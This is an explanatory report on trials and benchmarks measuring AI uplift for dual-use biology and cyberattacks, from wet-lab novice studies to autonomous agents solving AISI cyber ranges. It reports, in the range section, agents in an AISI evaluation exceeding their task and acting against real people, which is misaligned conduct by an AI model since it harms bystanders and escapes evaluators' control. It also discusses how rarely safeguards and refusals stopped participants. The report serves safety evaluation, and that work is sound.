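Differences between groups in the same trial are still meaningful, because the participants did the same task and the same graders scored them. The gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in Anthropic's 2025 trial is therefore better evidence of progress than the gap between Opus 4 and any later model. A developer could make the same kind of comparison for later models by including an older model in each new trial. If people with Opus 4 scored 50% on the new task and people with the new model scored 75%, the difference would not depend on how either trial's internet-only group had done. This would require another group of participants, who are scarce, and the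 older model must still be available.

Failures are easier to compare across trials than ratios, though only roughly, because the graders and standards differed. Every plan in the Opus 4 trial contained a critical failure, no plan in the Mythos Preview trial was fully viable, and no submission in the exercises up to Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results don't prove that plans stayed equally bad, but they do mean that Anthropic has reported repeated gains in written biological work without reporting a plan that its graders expected to succeed.

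Fixed sets of questions allow more exact comparisons because every model answers the same ones. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, used them to find out what newer models can do that older ones could not. They applied item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

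*P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A question is most informative about a model that has an even chance of answering it correctly (*P* = 0.5). The information it provides is *a²P(1 − P)*, so a question that a model gets right 99% of the time provides about 1/25 as much information as one it gets right half the time.

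Ellison and colleagues found that many of the biology questions no longer separated the models. Among the questions that still did, recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. An overall average would understate this progress because scores on the many easy questions have no room left to improve.

The benchmark results are evidence that models kept improving at dangerous biology after they had passed the easy tests. No people took part, so the results bear only on model inability. A model may correctly answer the hardest questions about laboratory work while its users still fail at the bench, so these results make trials that include the physical work more important.

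## Trials with novices at the computer and in the laboratory

Two trials from February 2026 went beyond written attack plans and tests of the model alone, and their results appear to conflict. In one, novices solving hard biology problems at a computer were more than three times as accurate with AI models as without them. In the other, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those with models completed the central tasks no more often than those without. Both trials used leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models explains little of the difference.

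### Biology problems at the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people, most with backgrounds in fields such as English, psychology or film, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using several AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Participants had up to an hour and a half for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

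The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), and it is larger than the ratio between the two percentages. Novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, so the figure implies

*odds with models = 4.16 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.22*

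*accuracy with models = 0.22 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 18%*

Zhang and colleagues estimate, after adjustment, that novices with models answered just over 17% of questions correctly, about three and a half times the rate of novices without them. Scores were low partly because many questions had several correct options, and participants had to choose exactly the right set.

Using models raised accuracy from 5.1% to 27.7% on questions about practical problems in virology, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on questions about working with human pathogens. The one exception was the longest task, a virology design problem in several parts, on which people scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have left little for the models to add. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right information,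 and an attacker who already had the right papers would gain less.

Novices with models also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On the virology questions, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts did better on a set about molecular biology techniques, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The comparison favours the novices, though, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

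On most of the question sets, the models did better alone than the novices did with them. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices using them. Many participants would have done better to copy the model's answer, but 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Checking is sensible, but the novices judged the results poorly. When those with models reported complete confidence in an answer, they scored only about 45% on average. The novices therefore failed to use some of the models' knowledge, an inability that has nothing to do with laboratory skill.

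### How far refusals got in the way

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because it comes from automated coding of participants' free-text comments, which counts anyone who met a refusal but did not write about it as having had no difficulty. The coding also seems unreliable, since it found mentions of a model refusing in the comments of 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of those without, who had no model to refuse them.

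When the researchers gave four models the longest virology task directly, two refused most or all of it. That task was one of the more alarming ones. Most of the other questions were about ordinary laboratory problems, which a model has little reason to refuse.

The large gains are stronger evidence about safeguards than the comments. Participants got substantial help from models that still had safeguards, so neither model inability nor refusal prevented uplift on these questions. But the study doesn't show how often the models would have refused a request for help with a weapon.

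### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial from late June to late August 2025. They assigned 77 novices to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields, although few had much laboratory experience. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours).

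The participants attempted five tasks based on the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, all with harmless materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes and a final exercise in measuring RNA. Staff told participants the goal of each task, but participants had to find a procedure, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters did not limit the help available.

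The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, as did five of the 76 without them. The results below combine figures from the paper and from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | With models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
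| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the models probably helped somewhat. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models remained. In cell culture, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). That last result would be weak evidence alone, because the researchers tested several tasks in two ways without correcting for the number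 of tests, but the other small gains make it more persuasive.

To combine the tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which estimates the range of effects that the data make plausible and uses results from one task to inform the estimate for another. For a typical task of this kind, access to AI raised the success rate by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimated factor was about 1.3, even though one fewer person completed all three with AI than without it. Only nine people completed all three, so the estimate depends more on the pattern across all five tasks than on that difference. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is a reasonable best guess rather than a test they had planned in advance.

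### What the trial could detect

Success was much rarer than the researchers had planned for, and rarer than specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted. The arcsine formula used earlier for study sizes gives the lowest success rate with AI, *p₂*, that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting when 6.6% of the control group succeeded:

*2 arcsin √p₂ = 2 arcsin √0.066 + 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 76.5) ≈ 0.97*

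*p₂ ≈ 22%*

The trial's exact one-sided test gives nearly the same result. AI would have had to more than triple the success rate for the trial to detect the effect reliably.

The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points fewer successes with models to about 7 points more. A rise from 6.6% to 22% is therefore unlikely, but a rise to 13%, about double, still fits the data.

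The same few people seem to have done well at several tasks. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about 2.8% of the group with models and 2.2% of the other group would have managed both. At least 5.2% and 6.6% did, because those percentages completed the core, which required both tasks. These are tiny numbers, but Hong and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The amount people used the models did not clearly predict success. The most able participants may therefore matter more than the average for estimating the danger from attackers, but a trial of this size provides the least information about them.

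For mid-2025 models, the trial is the best available support for the inability explanation. About 95% of novices with AI failed to complete three separate, somewhat simplified tasks, even though they had eight weeks, a full laboratory and models with their classifiers turned off. An attacker would have to do harder work and join the steps together. But five people completed the core tasks with only the internet. For people like them, something other than a lack of AI help must explain why they could not or would not go further.

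### Earlier laboratory pilots

Before this trial, hands-on evidence came from very small or short studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On their first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of what novices could do alone.

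The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down. The researchers concluded that such studies should record how AI helps or misleads people at each step, instead of relying on significance tests. Their pilot had too few people to do much else, but the later trial shows that the advice also applies to larger studies.

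Anthropic's eight-person pilot, mentioned earlier, was smaller still.

### Why the gain was smaller in the laboratory

The gain was about 3.5-fold in the computer study and about 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The studies measured different things, since answering a question correctly is only one of many steps in completing an experiment. The smaller effect in the laboratory could be due to participants' manual skill, the models' advice or how participants asked for it.

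Hong and colleagues offer some evidence that written advice was a poor way to teach the work. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from a description.

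The trials also suggest that tests of biological knowledge overstate how useful models are to novices. Experts write the questions, using the right terms and including the necessary details. A novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong.

Hong and colleagues noticed that models often made mistakes in the part of molecular cloning that is done entirely at a computer. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the other group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. At the time, the models' mistakes seemed to be a minor factor, because nearly everyone with models who requested materials appeared to get the right ones in the end.

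### The reanalysis of the cloning task

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 paper by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, showed that the models' errors had mattered much more. The researchers re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had recorded that, of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, 56 requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task. Most people therefore seemed to have had the right plan but failed to carry it out in the laboratory.

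But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed what they used in their final attempt. Counting the four people already recorded as wrong, 27 had used the wrong combination, and four more had chosen the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 had made the computer-based choices correctly and could have succeeded in the laboratory.

The 12 successes are therefore 41% of the people who could have succeeded, where the original coding implied 21%. The success rate for the whole group with models splits into two parts:

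*12/77 = (29/77) × (12/29)*

*16% ≈ 38% × 41%*

The stage before the laboratory work reduced the chance of success about as much as the laboratory work did. Some people failed at this first stage because they never requested materials, perhaps having run out of time or interest. But 31 of the 60 who did request materials began their final attempt with a plan that could not work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also did much worse on poorly written questions, which novices tend to write. This makes it hard to separate the model's inability from the user's. A novice who asks a vague question and gets a wrong answer has used the model badly, but a better model might have worked out what the novice needed and answered correctly.

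If a 2026 model had led all 60 people to the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who got the first part right may also have been better in the laboratory, and some of the others might have made a different mistake later.

Even on that assumption, the effect on the whole sequence would be limited. If twice as many people with models had completed all three core tasks, the rate would have risen from 5.2% to about 10%, still far below the 22% that the trial could reliably detect. A repeat trial of the same size could therefore miss a real improvement in the models' advice unless the newer models also helped with the other tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues forecast that future trials could find greater uplift, which is plausible, but nobody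 has yet tested this with people in a laboratory.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

For the cloning task, the reanalysis removes much of the laboratory trial's support for the view that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. That support first looked strong because participants failed despite having access to models that beat experts on written questions. But about half of those who reached the bench in the cloning task arrived with the wrong plan. Hands-on difficulty may still have been serious, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed, though later bad advice could have caused some of those failures too.

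In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio had argued a week earlier that the idea of such a barrier is too broad. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to rank skills by how hard they are to learn. They think a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a procedure and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They consider only the skills that take longest to learn, which they call expert judgement, a real barrier to novices, and they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

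Two figures have been cited as evidence that basic laboratory skills are within reach: the United States awarded 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, and 7,500 students enter a yearly competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of these students have teachers who notice their mistakes, and an isolated attacker would have no such help.

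The trial by Hong and colleagues is a better test because nobody taught the participants, and it partly supports the argument. Without AI, 78% learned to measure small volumes accurately, and 55% kept cells alive to the required standard. The researchers had expected cell culture to be harder because it relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Virus production was much harder, and only 12% succeeded without AI. That figure understates what people could learn, because participants had to make progress with cell culture first, which left them less time for virus production.

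The disagreement is therefore about whether an attack would require expert judgement as well as routine skills. The trial cannot settle this, because its tasks had known solutions and its organisers had checked that the equipment and materials worked. A real attacker would face failures without being sure that the procedure was right. Jia and colleagues' claim about the simplest route is also an expert opinion, and the biosecurity experts who tested ChatGPT agent in 2025 gave more weight to how much practical judgement a beginner would still need.

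If expert judgement is the main barrier, it matters whether 2026 models can supply it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to decide what to do next. Each task had 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of them. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, agents often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

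This suggests that recent models still lack some of the judgement that an experienced scientist would add. It does not directly measure what an attacker would need, because choosing the next step in original research is harder than repairing a known procedure. A sensible choice could also lose marks for differing from the laboratory's. When a model needs a hint, a trained user might supply it without noticing, but a novice would not know that one was needed.

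Judgement also includes reading messy results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from published charts may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with daily. OpenAI reports progress between its recent models but says weaknesses remain.

Some of what looked like tacit knowledge in 2025 was ordinary model error, which newer models have reduced. Some of the rest is manual skill that many people can acquire with practice. The judgement needed when an experiment fails for no obvious reason seems most likely to remain a barrier, though how much of one depends on what the user can contribute.

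### The missing trials

By early December 2026, no repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial and improve its methods. Until a repeat is published, the best laboratory evidence about novices concerns models well over a year old, and the reanalysis gives a specific reason not to extend the result to newer models.

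A more basic objection is that novices may be the wrong people to test. A lack of manual skill stopped many participants, but someone with a few years of laboratory experience already has that skill, and is better able to ask precise questions and notice bad answers. Such a person may instead lack knowledge from a neighbouring field, which models are good at supplying.

The same AI help could have very different effects. Suppose, for example, that success requires both a workable plan and competent execution, and AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 20% to 60%.

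| | Chance of competent execution | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Trained person | 60% | 12% | 36% | 24 points |

The relative uplift is threefold in both cases, but the trained person gains six times as many percentage points. A trial with novices could easily miss a rise from 2% to 6%, and the larger effect on trained people would then go unnoticed.

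The example assumes that trained people start with no better plan than novices. A virologist working in their specialty might already have a good plan and so gain little from AI. The largest gains may go to people between these extremes, such as a graduate student or a researcher from a nearby field. Novices also far outnumber trained people. At the success rates in the table, six novices using AI would produce as many expected successes as one trained person, so the objection supports testing both groups rather than ignoring novices.

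No published wet-lab uplift trial has tested people with substantial training. Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists found large gains in written work, but nobody carried out the plans. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but their participants had so little experience that this is almost no evidence about how much AI would help a graduate student. Hong and colleagues also mention demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers, which suggests that the effect on them could be larger.

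Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in his account for METR that trials with experts will be harder because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and work closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. He recommends starting pilots now so that researchers can improve the designs before they need the results. Trials in which individual graduate students repeat established, harmless procedures would avoid the difficulty of defining success and much of the need for stricter oversight. Active Site names PhD students as one group to which its method could extend.

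## Cyber uplift trials and the shift from chatbots to AI agents

Cyber trials usually use capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text that proves they succeeded. Researchers can give the same challenge to a person with a chatbot and to an AI agent working alone, which is not yet possible in a wet lab.

### Meta's trial with a 2024 chatbot

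*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each participant spent an hour on one challenge with search engines and no AI, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice in the first hour could explain some of the novices' gain. But some participants were short of time in the second hour, and some waited for long answers to finish because they did not want to interrupt the model.

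Meta also tested Llama 3 405B without a human partner. In 85 runs of a simulated attack, the model surveyed the target well but never broke in. The participants were therefore getting help from a model that could not complete the attack itself, and one experienced participant said that "the AI is as bad as I am". For this model, inability is a good explanation for the absence of serious attacks.

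### RAND's trial with the chatbots of 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to run a larger trial. This is the study by Aguirre and colleagues in which half of the people with AI had requests refused. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains: one on network operations, one on operating systems, and one on finding and exploiting software flaws. A random half had access to chatbots, whose models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

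Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, although participants had eight hours. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. The estimates were generally not significant, but the trial was too small to make this very reassuring. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 of them had AI and 39 did not. With an average success rate of 30%, the smallest gain that groups of this size can reliably detect is

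*2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 39) ≈ 29 percentage points*

On those assumptions, the trial would have missed a real 18-point gain more than half the time. The difference between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in two estimates.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the chatbot gave people some basic skill and the motivation to continue, rather than improving their work throughout. Onboarding could increase the number of people who attempt attacks even if most of them still fail. The researchers therefore advise developers to focus on not enabling new attackers, and companies to expect more persistent ones.

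Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These figures are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slower times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the gain.

For the chatbots of 2025, the results on the harder chains support the inability explanation, much as the laboratory trial did for biology. People with AI may have done somewhat better, but the help was rarely enough for them to complete a difficult task. However, refusals may explain some of the failures.

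### The same challenges given to agents

In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up that tested Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run programs by itself, on the same challenges. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened mainly when a process froze.

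Participants had usually failed at the harder challenges after a full working day with a chatbot. RAND's own staff ran the agents in the follow-up, which was not a second randomised trial, and they inferred that anyone who could install Claude Code would get the same results. This is plausible because the instructions were simple, though some novices might struggle with the installation or not notice that a process had frozen. In at least one case, an agent also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so its run was easier than a fresh attempt and took less time and money.

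RAND changed both the model and the way of using it, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Some evidence on the models comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which tracks progress with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed computing budget. It estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The chatbots in RAND's trial were the leading models of August 2025. Over the eight months from then to April 2026, the trend implies an increase of

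*2^(8 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 3.3 times*

Better models are therefore probably a large part of the explanation. But AISI's tasks test models working alone, so the trend does not show how much a 2026 model would have helped someone who could only ask it questions.

The way of working matters because a chatbot's user has to carry out each suggestion, read the result and decide what to tell the model next. Suppose a challenge requires 20 such exchanges, the user handles each correctly 90% of the time, and nobody catches the mistakes. The chance of getting through all 20 is

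*0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%*

An agent carries out its own suggestions, gets the results directly and can try again within seconds, so the user's skill has much less influence on the outcome. The computer-based biology trial had already shown signs of this, since models alone outscored, on most question sets, the novices using them.

Researchers could separate the two effects by adding two groups, one using 2025 models as agents and one using 2026 models as chatbots. No published study appears to have done this with the RAND challenges.

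### Whether uplift is still the right measure

If an agent does all the work, everyone who uses it has the same chance of success. Uplift is then

*uplift = A − b*

where *A* is the agent's chance of success and *b* is the person's chance without AI. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a novice who would never have succeeded gains 90 percentage points, and a specialist who would have succeeded 80% of the time gains 10. The difference depends entirely on the people. A trial with specialists could therefore report a small uplift for a very capable agent.

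Success per attempt also does not measure scale. The specialist gains only 10 points on one target, but could run fifty agents against fifty targets without supervising any of them. For agents, the success rate, the time and cost of a successful run, and the human attention required are more informative than the difference between two groups of people.

OpenAI's definition of its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", already reflects this shift. *Path to Astra* (2026) applies the label to a model that, if suitably equipped, could discover new flaws and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's High threshold for biology, by contrast, refers to the help a model gives novices.

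Human trials are still useful for studying the parts of an attack that the agent does not do, such as choosing a target, avoiding arrest and turning access to a network into money or damage. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), a position paper, argues that tests of ability must be combined with evidence about whether attackers adopt the models and how much harm that could cause. In its case study, models complied with most requests for help with cyber tasks but were only moderately accurate, and the paper judged the resulting risk moderate. Those models were used as assistants, so the rating is weak evidence about the agents of 2026, but the argument for measuring adoption and harm still applies.

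Testing the agent alone first would be cheaper than starting with a human trial. If the agent completes the task, a trial with novices adds little beyond checking that they can start the agent. If it fails, a human trial can show whether a person can help it past the point where it got stuck, and that person would probably need to be skilled.

### What skilled users gain

Two studies compared skilled and less skilled people, and they partly disagree. EURECOM, a French research institute, ran an experiment with Arizona State University and the University of Padua on reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders use this skill to analyse malicious software, and attackers use it to find weaknesses. The researchers recruited 24 experts and 24 novices, and each solved one challenge with an AI assistant and one without. Comparing each person's results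 with and without AI removes much of the variation in skill that makes small trials imprecise.

With the assistant, novices understood the programs about 98% faster, which brought them up to the experts' speed. Experts did not become significantly faster overall. They recognised standard algorithms two to three times as quickly, but spent much of the time they saved on the unfamiliar parts. In about a fifth of sessions, participants, including experts, followed false leads from the model, such as flaws that did not exist, and spent up to twice as long on that part of the program.

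The Meta and RAND trials also found larger gains for less skilled people, though their estimates were uncertain. All three studies gave people an assistant that answered questions or explained code. An expert already knows much of what such an assistant can offer and has to spend time checking the rest.

Hack The Box, the training company whose platform Meta had used, compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that worked without AI in a three-day competition with 36 challenges, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Teams with agents had a solve rate 3.2 times as high overall and 1.7 times as high among the top 5%. The best teams with agents also finished challenges about four times as fast. Among weaker teams, those with agents sometimes solved more challenges but were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive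 loops.

These results suggest that agents make skilled people much faster, unlike the assistants in the reverse-engineering experiment. But the evidence is weak because teams chose whether to use agents. A team that could set up a working agent before a competition was probably more skilled or more motivated than the average team, which could account for much of the 3.2-fold difference. Comparing only the top 5% reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, that comparison included only six teams with agents.

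The weaker teams' difficulties may be consistent with RAND's follow-up. The teams used the agents available at the time of the competition, whose results appeared in March 2026, and faced different and possibly harder challenges. A user's skill matters little when an agent can complete the task, but when it can't, a skilled user notices that it has gone wrong and redirects it, while a novice may let it continue for hours. Experienced attackers are therefore likely to gain most from agents on targets just beyond what the agents can manage alone.

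### From passive targets to hardened networks

In RAND's challenges, nobody monitored the systems or tried to stop the attack. Success therefore shows that an agent can exploit a vulnerable, undefended system, and many real systems are in roughly that condition because their owners have not installed updates. It shows much less about whether an agent could successfully attack a bank or an electricity company with security staff. RAND concludes that such challenges may soon be too easy to be informative and that future tests need active defenders.

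AISI has built a series of harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. The first, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's follow-up, completed an average of 16 steps, so solving all of RAND's challenges did not mean it could take over a whole network.

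A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an organisation with operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Attacking such equipment is one of the more likely ways a cyberattack could cause a catastrophe. Mythos Preview failed to complete this range in April because it got stuck in the office systems, so the result did not show whether it could attack the industrial ones. A newer version completed the range in May.

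"Zero Energy", AISI's hardest range, took five months to build. The security company SpecterOps helped design it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results.

| Range | Model | Date reported | Successful runs |
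|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | All 11 completed runs |
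| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

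Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at the usual 95% confidence level, a true success rate of at least

*0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%*

The 78% success rate comes from repeated tests on one network. It shows that the model is reliable there, but the rate across similarly protected companies could be different.

Zero Energy also had weaknesses that a real target might not share. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. AISI had to switch off one of Windows' security features, and a network misconfiguration gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. The models also had their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human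 attacker, though it thinks a person steering the agent could improve the results.

The absence of a security team may matter more than the other caveats, because evasion was the only area in which an outside evaluation found no progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive abilities, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of 226 challenges, which used real software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra had 86 successes, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An agent that breaks in reliably but is no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection might do well on AISI's ranges and still fail against an organisation that monitors its network.

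Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. During one AISI cyber evaluation, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. After reporting the incident in August 2026, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter controls. Those controls make tests safer for outsiders, but they may make an agent look less capable than it would be if an attacker used it.

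### The missing measure of defenders' gains

None of these tests measures how much the same models help defenders. If defenders repair weaknesses fast enough, attackers' success rate could stay constant or fall even as AI makes attackers more skilled. Biology has no close equivalent to such quick repairs, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

Some evidence suggests that defenders gain too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-specialists detected intrusions significantly better when they worked with a model. When AISI tried several recent models on its own systems, each found problems worth fixing. But these results use a different scale from the attack tests, so nobody can subtract one from the other to get a net effect.

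Attackers may also be able to use the models more freely than defenders, because they can let an agent experiment and accept that it will sometimes break something, a risk that a hospital or bank cannot take with its own network. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects this imbalance to increase AI-enabled attacks as automated defences struggle to keep pace. A useful trial would pit attackers with AI against defenders with AI, but its result would depend heavily on the defenders' skill.

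### Restrictions on the strongest cyber models

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their strongest cyber models. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). It did not plan to make the model generally available. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, the company said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

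OpenAI chose a wider release with stronger safeguards. It first delayed GPT-6 Astra after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. Days later, it offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The leading models had often refused many defenders' requests. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with its more advanced offensive functions blocked. Approved defenders can apply for fuller access. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

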